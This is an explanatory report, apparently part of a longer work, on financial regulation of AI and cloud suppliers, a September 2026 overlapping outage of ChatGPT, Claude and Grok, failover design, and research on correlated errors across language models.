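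DORA allows the authorities to designate an AI developer as a critical provider. The criteria count indirect dependence through subcontractors, so a developer could qualify even if most banks reached its models through another company. But the authorities based the first list of critical providers on contract registers from early 2025, when fewer important services depended on AI.

The list also omits Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for a great many websites. An outage at Cloudflare disrupted services around the world on 18 November 2025, the day the authorities published the list. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, considers such omissions more revealing than the list itself, because suppliers outside it have caused disruptive incidents.

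The lead authority can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a supplier refuses to supply information, obstructs an inspection or does not report what it has done about a recommendation, the authority can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. The total is at most about 0.5% of a year's turnover, which a large technology company could afford. Each member state sets the penalties for banks that break the rules.

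These payments do not force a supplier to follow the recommendations themselves. It can decline and give its reasons, and the authority can publicise a refusal it finds poorly explained. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. The threat is serious for a supplier that banks can replace. If they can't replace it, such an order would cause much the same disruption that the supervisors want to prevent, so the exit plans matter to the supervisors as well as to the banks.

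Many of the suppliers are American. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. Some entries on the list are already European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland, but Bloomberg and IBM appear under their American parent companies. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the authorities' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary can answer letters and admit inspectors, but engineers at the parent company may make the decisions that keep the service running.

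### The British regime

The United Kingdom has a separate regime for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates these suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and it considers how important the services are and which firms use them (HM Treasury, 2024). According to the law firm Linklaters, a designation takes about six months, with three for the supplier to make its case and up to three more for a decision.

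The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They followed a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms, and a January 2026 report on AI in finance from Parliament's Treasury Committee (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software, market data and payment systems. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the government expects the total to stay small, although the law sets no maximum.

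None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, so Britain, like the EU, oversees AI mainly through the cloud companies. Five of the nine are also on the EU's list. Bloomberg, which now has to deal with two sets of supervisors, responded to its designation by calling for a coherent global approach.

The Bank of England and the two other regulators can set requirements for the suppliers directly. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and incident reports to regulators and affected customers. The regulators can censure a supplier publicly or, as a last resort, restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial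 firms. Designation does not license a supplier or certify that its AI model gives good answers. A bank remains responsible for choosing a supplier and planning for its failure.

Dependence on AI has grown faster than this supervision. The share of firms using AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in the October 2026 survey, according to DIGIT, though the regulators warned against direct comparisons because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed. In the 2024 survey, the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of all reported model providers, compared with 73% for the three largest cloud providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. By that measure, the supply of models was less concentrated than the supply of cloud services, which lends some support to supervising the cloud companies first.

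In the 2026 survey, 40% of firms rated critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years. Wraight also reports that few firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, so 81% relied on contracts and on assurances from their suppliers. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation for a failure, but the bank can't use it to predict how a replacement model will behave.

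The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advances in AI are tying financial firms more closely together through "common technologies and providers". It also describes cyber and operational risks as a growing threat to financial stability. The Bank told Parliament that a group it set up with the Financial Conduct Authority is studying the concentration of model suppliers, but by early December this work had not led to any AI developer being designated.

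### When a provider runs out of money

An insolvent provider may stop its service for good. DORA accounts for this by requiring a bank to secure the return of its data and to consider which insolvency law would apply to the supplier and what might delay urgent data recovery. These requirements do not provide money for the computers and staff needed to keep the model running while customers leave.

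Internet Policy Review defines a "continuity-funding gap" as the difference between what it costs to keep, move or safely close a service and the funds that someone can lawfully spend in time. In two earlier failures, the money came from different sources. In October 2022, when a court ordered the liquidation of UKCloud, a cloud provider to British public bodies, the government supplied £20 million in working capital. By the following February the customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. Cyxtera, an American data centre company, entered bankruptcy protection in June 2023. Some of its lenders committed up to $200 million, subject to court approval, and the company said its platform kept running normally.

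UKCloud and Cyxtera were not AI developers. Builder.ai, a software developer that entered insolvency proceedings in 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash, is a closer comparison, but published accounts give little detail about what happened to its customers' unfinished projects. UKCloud and Cyxtera are therefore better evidence, and in both cases somebody had a reason to pay to keep the service running. A government might do the same for a model used by hospitals or large banks, but a small lender that relies on a less popular model probably shouldn't count on such help.

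The financing of data centres complicates matters because the AI supplier may be several contracts away from the lenders, who can influence what happens to a data centre after a default. A separate company often owns the building and borrows to pay for it, and a technology company's rent repays the debt. In one case described in Internet Policy Review, a company set up for a data centre campus in Louisiana issued $27.3 billion of debt, and Meta agreed to lease the facilities. The terms cover how investors get their money back if the leases end, but they don't establish whether services that use the site could continue.

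The Bank of England calls AI financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". It can be circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. Trouble at one company could then spread to others, including a bank's backup AI provider. A model whose weights anyone can download offers some protection, because the bank can keep a copy and use it after the developer closes. The bank would still need suitable computers and people who can run the model.

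### Whether the rules are worth their cost

Much of the cost of an exit plan is fixed. Suppose the fraud plan described above costs a large bank €500,000 a year in staff time, tests and fees for a second model, and that a serious outage without a plan would cost it €5 million. The plan pays for itself if it prevents one such outage every ten years. A bank a tenth of the size might lose only €500,000 in the same outage but still spend €300,000 a year on its plan, which would then have to prevent an outage about every 20 months to pay for itself. DORA requires supervisors to apply the rules in proportion to a firm's size and risk, which helps small banks, but they still have to fill in the register.

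Under DORA, the designated suppliers pay for their own oversight and can presumably pass some of the cost on to their customers. British regulators are still consulting on how to recover their costs, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report on incidents under DORA. If suppliers cause a third of the failures, even perfect supervision of them would leave the other two thirds. But counting failures probably understates suppliers' importance, because a fault at one cloud company can stop hundreds of banks at once, while a bank's own mistake mostly affects its own customers. The best argument for making the duties compulsory is that a single bank has little reason to spend money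 on preventing losses at other banks.

The case for exit plans is fairly strong where an AI model does work that a bank cannot suspend for a day, because the bank can rehearse the switch and learn from it even if no outage occurs. There is less evidence for direct supervision of suppliers, because the EU chose its first companies only in November 2025 and Britain's oversight began only in July 2026. For AI, supervisors would gain more immediately by using the registers to find out which models important services depend on, which they need to know before deciding whether to designate a developer.

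## The day ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from SpaceX's AI business SpaceXAI, failed within an hour and a half of each other. An exit plan usually depends on other suppliers still working when one fails, but a company that used one of these services and kept another as its backup could have lost both.

### What failed and what kept working

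Claude's main outage began first. Anthropic started investigating at 6:26 a.m. Pacific time and had found the cause by 6:41, according to its status notices, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026). The errors affected Claude's website, its coding assistant and the interface that other companies' software uses to call the models. Some models kept working. Anthropic listed the Mythos, Fable and Opus families as affected, but not Sonnet 5, a smaller model. By 8:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, and the incident ended at 9:16.

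Grok's problems began at about 6:30 and affected its website, mobile apps and API. The outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes, the longest of the three, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026).

ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, unavailable to some users from about 7:43, and that a fix was in place by about 8:17. But Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors. The company did not mark the incident resolved until 9:55, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

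Ticong calculates that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the time from the start of OpenAI's routing error to Claude's recovery. If OpenAI's fix at 8:17 solved the problem for most users, the overlap was closer to 34 minutes.

Google's Gemini probably kept working for most people. Google never reported an outage, although Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* mentions outside monitoring that showed Gemini requests failing between about 7:45 and 8:15. Businesses that called OpenAI's models from their own software may also have been less affected than ChatGPT users, because OpenAI's notice listed only parts of ChatGPT and Codex. However, Duke University's computing department warned in *AI* (Duke IT, 2026) that other applications relying on OpenAI's models might have trouble.

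The failures also affected people who had no contract with the AI providers. Cursor, a programming tool, had problems for two hours and 14 minutes because of the fault at Anthropic, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026).

### Three explanations and a shared data centre

OpenAI blamed the routing error, Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" that it did not describe, and SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Nobody has established a common cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found nothing in the public status information to demonstrate a shared cloud or network failure, and WIRED noted that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare reported no outages that day. Some coverage blamed an incident in an Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*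 found no such incident in Microsoft's published history.

Claude and Grok do, however, have a known connection. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI, which apologised to its "impacted compute partners". According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, SpaceX's data centres in the Memphis area. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the arrangement has since grown, with Anthropic's October filing putting the total at up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

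So the Memphis outage could have caused some or all of Claude's trouble. The timing fits, because the two services failed within minutes of each other. Most Claude models then recovered long before Grok did, perhaps because Anthropic moved work from Memphis to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which it also uses, or because it had a different fault altogether. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related to the data centre. According to Notebookcheck, the company had openly blamed "an upstream cloud provider" for another fault a week earlier, so its silence this time is slight evidence against a link.

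OpenAI's failure is harder to connect to Memphis. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that some users suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events is consistent with this, but OpenAI did not mention unusual traffic. The same explanation fits Gemini's failed requests slightly better. Monitors saw them for half an hour, almost exactly the period of OpenAI's routing error, when Gemini was the only one of the four big services without a confirmed fault.

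### What a second provider is worth

A backup is worth much less if it shares causes of failure with the main provider. If two providers are each down for 1% of a 90-day quarter (21.6 hours) and their failures are independent, they are down together for about 13 minutes. If a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause, they are down together for about 2.3 hours, with 2.16 hours due to the shared cause and about ten minutes due to chance.

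If two providers are each down for a fraction *u* of the time, and a fraction *s* of that downtime has a common cause, both are down for about *su* + ((1 − *s*)*u*)² of the time. Because *u* is small, the first term is much larger than the second unless *s* is very close to zero. The table applies this formula to two providers and a similar one to three, assuming that each is down 1% of the time and that a common cause takes all of them down.

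| Share of downtime with a common cause | Two providers both down, per quarter | Three providers all down, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 1% | 26 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 2 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes |

When a tenth of the downtime comes from causes the providers share, adding a third provider saves only ten minutes a quarter. Halving those shared causes would save about an hour. A customer with two providers may therefore gain more by finding out which cloud each one runs on than by signing a third contract.

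The 1% in this example is somewhat pessimistic. In the 90 days to early September, ChatGPT was down for about eight hours (99.64% availability) and Claude's website for about 13 (99.4%), according to the companies' own figures, reported by Notebookcheck. If those failures were independent, the two would be down together for less than three minutes a quarter. At that rate, it would take about eight years to accumulate 93 minutes of overlap.

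Outages are more likely during working hours, when engineers release most changes and customers send the most traffic, so this does not prove a common cause. If every outage fell within the same 50 hours of each week, the overlap expected by chance would more than triple. A 93-minute overlap would then happen about every two and a half years, and a 34-minute one roughly once a year. These estimates are rough, partly because the published percentages average over partial failures. They suggest that the overlap between ChatGPT and Claude was unusual, but that chance could explain it.

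### Whether AI outages are becoming more common

Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, counted six days of severe disruption at ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. These figures are from IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary on the engineering society's blog. A day counts if US users file more than ten times a service's median number of daily reports.

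Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Most of the increase therefore came from Claude, which was gaining customers very quickly, and Ookla attributes its record to the strain of that growth. The typical daily number of reports about ChatGPT fell.

The method may exaggerate the trend. If Ookla took each median over the whole period of more than fifteen months, a service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it had become no less reliable. The number of reports also depends on who visits the site. On 3 September, Downdetector's reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, whereas Pulsetic, another monitoring service, received at most 11 an hour for OpenAI and 185 for Claude. These counts don't measure how many people could not work, or for how long. Ookla's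 figures are decent evidence that more people noticed AI outages in early 2026, but they don't include the percentages needed for the arithmetic.

### Where common causes come from

Earlier outages show that two suppliers can depend on the same infrastructure. In June 2025, Google Cloud sent out a policy update with some blank fields, which reached its systems around the world within seconds. The blanks triggered a software defect, and many Google services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company, then lost several services, including one for running AI models, because a storage system it relied on stopped working during the Google failure. As Tauschek observes, a customer of both companies did not have two independent suppliers.

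In October 2025 a fault in the system that directs traffic to an AWS database spread to many other Amazon services in one region. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, and ChatGPT was among the products affected. Ookla counted more than 315,000 reports about it in the United States. A customer whose software ran on AWS and whose backup was ChatGPT might have lost access to both.

AI providers can also depend on the same data centres. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, which ARI cites in its proposal for an AI sector. Cloud companies usually guard against fires and floods by dividing a region among several sites some distance apart, but an attacker can choose to hit more than one. If two AI providers rent computers at the damaged sites, a customer in that region loses both, however good their software is. Recovery can take longer than the hours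 engineers often need to reverse a bad update, because a damaged building needs new equipment. A bank or ministry may also be unable to switch to data centres abroad if the law requires its data to stay in the country.

A customer often can't discover these connections from the outside. It can ask providers which clouds and regions they use, but the answers may go out of date. SpaceX began renting its Memphis capacity to Anthropic only in May 2026. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* explains that SpaceX had not built the site uniformly enough to add it to a larger training cluster. A bank that chose Claude and Grok in April because they ran on different computers could have had a shared dependency by June without changing anything itself.

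### How failover works

Failover to another AI provider depends on software, often called a gateway, that sits between the customer's programs and the models. For example, the online lender's chat assistant, coding assistant and fraud program all send their requests to the gateway, which passes them to the main provider and monitors the responses.

The gateway first has to detect a failure. It might send each model a short test question every 30 seconds and check that the answer arrives on time and in the right form. Tauschek advises customers to test the exact models and functions they use instead of waiting for the provider's status page. On 3 September OpenAI opened its incident about 15 minutes after the routing error began, and Duke's computing department told its users about Claude about two hours after Anthropic had started investigating. A general check could also have missed the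 failure, because a test of Sonnet 5 might well have passed while Opus 5 was failing. For the same reason, a customer could have kept working that morning by switching to a smaller Claude model, without a second provider.

The gateway retries a failed request before switching providers, because a second attempt often works. It should wait longer before each retry, perhaps one second, then two, then four, plus a small random delay. The waits protect the provider, because if thousands of programs fail together and each immediately retries three times, a struggling service can receive up to four times its normal traffic. The random delay keeps the programs from all retrying in the same second.

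After enough failures, a part of the gateway called a circuit breaker stops sending requests to the main provider. For instance, if half of the last 20 requests failed, the breaker might send everything to the backup for a minute, then let a single request through to test whether the main service has recovered. It is safer to bring traffic back gradually, since a provider that has just restarted can easily fail again.

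The backup also has to give usable answers. The lender's fraud program might require a single number, while the backup model, given the same prompt, writes a sentence containing the number. The program cannot parse the sentence, so the payment waits as if no model had answered. Engineers can prevent this by running a set of real prompts through both models whenever either one changes. Tauschek's list of things to test also includes tool use, safety rules, speed, cost and where the data goes. Both models could still make the same mistake, which no health check will catch.

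An agent's task is harder to move to a backup model than a single question. Suppose an agent has approved a refund and is about to write to the customer when its model fails. If the backup restarts the task, it may pay the refund twice. Engineers usually prevent this by saving the agent's progress outside the model and giving each payment its own number, so that the payment system ignores a second request with the same number. They call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

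Even good failover takes time. If a provider's 21.6 hours of downtime consist of ten outages, and the gateway needs five minutes to detect each one and switch, the lender loses 50 minutes of service a quarter. That is almost four times as long as two independent providers would be down at the same time by chance. The gateway can fail too, so it needs a backup.

The lender can test these arrangements by deliberately switching off its main model. Ticong suggests that during the test employees should be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rewriting their prompts or waiting for an engineer. The lender may decide that a second model is not worth the effort for some tasks. During an outage, summaries of old loans can wait until the evening, and the chat assistant can show a telephone number.

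### When too many customers choose the same backup

Failover moves work to another provider, which needs enough computers to do it. Suppose one provider handles 60% of all AI traffic, a second handles 30% and a third 10%. If the largest fails and all its customers switch to the second, the second provider's traffic rises from 30 units to 90, three times its normal load. If the customers split between the other two in proportion to size, each gets two and a half times its normal load, so spreading the work does not help much.

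A provider with a fifth more capacity than it normally needs could serve 36 of those 90 units. If it tried to accept all 90, it would respond more slowly, programs would time out and retry, and it might fail for its original customers as well. It can avoid this by refusing requests above a set limit. It would be sensible to serve existing customers first, but that would leave the newcomers without the backup they were counting on.

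A backup therefore works best for a customer when few others have one. If a tenth of the largest provider's traffic can switch automatically, the second provider's load rises from 30 units to 36, which it can just manage. If half can switch, its load doubles. Regulators who encourage every bank to arrange a second provider could improve each bank's plan on paper while making it less likely that all the plans work at the same time. A customer can pay a provider to reserve capacity, but those computers would sit idle most of the time, like a hospital's backup generator.

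There is no firm evidence that a chain reaction of this kind has yet brought down a major AI provider. Tauschek treats it as one possible explanation for the 3 September failures, alongside coincidence. The risk seems likely to grow as more companies install gateways, because software can redirect millions of requests in seconds, while people take longer to switch to another chatbot.

### The November outages and two remedies

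*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists a run of American outages in November 2026 that had less in common with one another than the three AI failures did. On 12 November a bug that Microsoft had introduced in July stopped its email and office services, including Copilot, for almost 24 hours. On the 13th a failure at Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, affected more than 10,000 companies, and a telecommunications fault led the Federal Aviation Administration to stop takeoffs nationwide. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had separate failures on the 16th, and Apple had one on the 17th.

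None of these was a cyberattack, and as far as anyone can tell they were unrelated. They involved different kinds of technology, including a cloud service, a bank's own machines and old air traffic equipment. They show that several large services can fail within a week by coincidence. A common cause is more plausible for the AI outages, because they happened within hours of each other in one industry where at least two of the companies share computers.

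The Workday case also shows that a backup system can cause an outage if engineers do not keep it properly separate. The failure came from an unintended connection between Workday's disaster recovery system and the databases its customers were using.

Kerravala wants businesses to treat outages as certain and to plan for losing a whole service, not just one server or data centre. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, puts more of the responsibility on governments. In *Outage Chaos*, Mir (2026) argues for the EFF that no single company's failure should be able to endanger people or disrupt the global economy, and that this requires less dependence on a few cloud monopolists. Mir proposes effective antitrust law and interoperability requirements, which make different companies' services work together. Mir compares the accidental loss of a vital service to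 a government-ordered internet shutdown, because people lose access either way.

Antitrust would not have prevented most of the November outages. JPMorgan Chase's fault was in its own systems, and the country has only one air traffic authority. Competition also did not prevent the failures of 3 September, when the services of three rival companies failed together. If regulators divided the AI market among more developers, but those developers all rented the same data centres, the common causes of failure would remain.

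But the EFF's argument is stronger on overload. If ten providers each handled a tenth of the traffic and one failed, the other nine would each take on only about 11% more work. Customers can't achieve that through careful engineering if one provider handles 60% of the traffic. Frontier models are so expensive to build that antitrust law may not produce ten developers, but it might produce more companies that host the same models on separate computers.

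Interoperability would help more directly by making a backup cheaper. If providers had to accept requests, tool descriptions and saved conversations in one common format, customers would not need to write and maintain two versions of their software, though they would still have to test their prompts on both models. For a single hospital or bank, better engineering is more useful in the short run, because the institution can rehearse a switch this month, while an antitrust case can take years. The rehearsal should apply the backup provider's actual usage limits, since a test with ten requests reveals very little about how the switch would go when everyone else is switching too.

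## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A backup model from another company can take over during an outage even if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the main model. It helps protect against wrong answers only if it correctly answers some of the questions that the main model gets wrong.

Suppose the online lender asks three models whether a payment is fraudulent and follows the majority, and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a given pair is wrong while the third model is right 0.9% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). There are three such pairs, and all three models are wrong together another 0.1% of the time, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the models are always wrong on the same payments, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the lender has paid for two extra models without reducing its errors.

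Real models' errors fall somewhere between uncorrelated and perfectly correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard formula for how often two models are both wrong. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, both are wrong on a fraction *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) of questions. For two models that each err 10% of the time, that is 1% of questions when the correlation is zero, 4.6% when it is 0.4, and 10% when it is one.

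Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Banks that buy from different companies avoid relying on the same model, but their models may still make the same mistakes.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

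*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that record how models answer the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The leaderboard from HELM, a Stanford University project, had answers from 71 models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to 14,042 questions with four options. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand for comparison.

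Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, the pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance.

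Models from the same company shared more wrong answers. With accuracy and other features held constant, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture, the underlying design of a model, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that recorded architecture. In the CV ratings, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

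On HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. The study estimated that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 14 percentage points more often than two average models did, compared with about five points on Hugging Face. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that also includes the probability a model gives each option.

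In one odd case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had publicly described a connection between them.

The chance figures are probably too low. People who write multiple-choice tests usually include a tempting wrong option, so when two students who had never met both got a question wrong, they would also pick the same wrong answer more than 33% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that give the same correct answer are also counted as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models.

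Better models can agree more often when they err and still share fewer errors overall. Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions might give the same wrong answer on 10% of all questions. Two better models that are each wrong on 5% can share errors on at most 5%, even if they always err together. A customer who switches to better models will usually see fewer mistakes, but a second model will probably catch a smaller proportion of those that remain.

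### Forecasts with no options to choose from

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested models without giving them tempting wrong options. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast to get its error. Across the three pairs of models, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

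Some of the questions had closed before the models' training ended, so the models might have known the answers. When Spiro left out the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident, the average correlation hardly changed.

More seriously, two forecasters' errors can correlate without any shared misconception. If both give every question a 50% chance, they miss by 50 percentage points in the same direction each time, and their errors have a correlation of one. The figure of 0.77 is therefore not comparable with correlations between right and wrong answers, and it likely exaggerates how similar the models are. Spiro also found that all three leaned towards "yes", which is better evidence of a shared fault.

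The study also tested whether people had begun to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than the eventual outcomes would explain. With so few questions, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

### Nine models, about two votes

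Correlated errors make a vote among several models less useful. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Kohli took the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under a formula from survey statistics, *k* models with an average correlation of *φ* are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. These nine models are worth about 2.2, and an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

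All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would have happened fewer than one time. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, so a customer who trusted every unanimous answer would be wrong about once in eleven cases. People disagree about many of these items, so the figures may be better for questions with definite answers.

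*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different developers seems to add some independence, but much less than the number of companies would suggest.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model, because several weaker models can outvote a stronger one. On a legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the combined vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

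*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) focuses on the questions that every model gets wrong. Neither a vote among the models nor a router, which is software that picks one model for each question, can produce a correct answer to these. Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). In a smaller test, 18 models all failed the same five of 63 hard programming problems.

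Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. When the answer options were removed from 79 of these questions, there were ten that every model got wrong. A model can guess correctly from a list, and with dozens of models at least one usually does. Businesses mostly ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of models look safer than it is.

How often a whole group of models fails together can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs. Suppose three models each get ten of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and each pair has two errors in common. The pairwise correlations are then the same whichever questions the pairs share. If every pair shares the same two errors, all three models fail on those two questions, and the majority is wrong twice. If each pair shares a different two, the three models never all fail together, but the majority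 is wrong six times.

### Choosing models that differ

If models' errors were independent, a customer could choose models by accuracy alone, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves for a simple case. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model that fails on different questions may be more useful.

Whether two models come from different developers is only a rough guide to whether they will fail on different questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models by using their internal activity to read their judgments of whether claims were true. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model's error rate matters as much as the correlation, so a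 customer gains little by choosing a more independent model that is wrong more often.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured differences between models directly. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare the answers. Two answers share a lot of structure if they take up much less space when compressed together than separately. After correcting for length and character frequency, they picked the most varied groups of five models. On ten benchmarks, majority votes in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This reduction of about a tenth is useful, but far smaller than independent errors would bring.

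### Why shared training data matters

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examine how far better training methods could prevent models from making the same mistakes. They ask how likely it is that several models trained on the same data will all misjudge the same person. If three models had separate data and each had a 10% chance of misjudging someone, all three would do so 0.1% of the time. With shared data, the chance can be much higher.

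A small group of qualified people may be missing from the data that models learn from. Suppose the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population and the models all learn from the same 1,000 randomly chosen records. There is a 37% chance that the records include nobody from the group. Every model may then reject the group's members, because the records contain no evidence that they are different. Reducing this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200.

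Cohen and colleagues proved that, in some cases of this kind, any sufficiently accurate method needs more data to bring the chance of a joint failure below *γ*. The required data increases by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/*γ*). Training more models on the same records doesn't help, because they all lack the same information.

Retraining can help when the error comes from random choices made during training. Cohen and colleagues proved this for "replicable" methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples when those choices stay the same. If the developer changes the random choices for each model, and each model is unlikely enough to misjudge a given person, the chance that they all do falls exponentially with the number of models.

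The theorem concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers in a worst case, so it does not measure how often commercial AI models fail together. It offers one explanation for the results of Kim and colleagues, because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A bank that wants its second model to catch different frauds may benefit more from giving that model different information, such as the bank's own records, than from switching to another developer.

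### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, whereas agricultural monoculture is dangerous mainly when a disease arrives.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is strong. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm's own ranking puts the strong applicant first 60% of the time, and the two firms' mistakes are independent. A software company sells a ranking that puts the strong applicant first 70% of the time, but every customer gets the same list. When either kind of ranking is wrong, the strong applicant is equally likely to come second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant.

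| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the shared ranking** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

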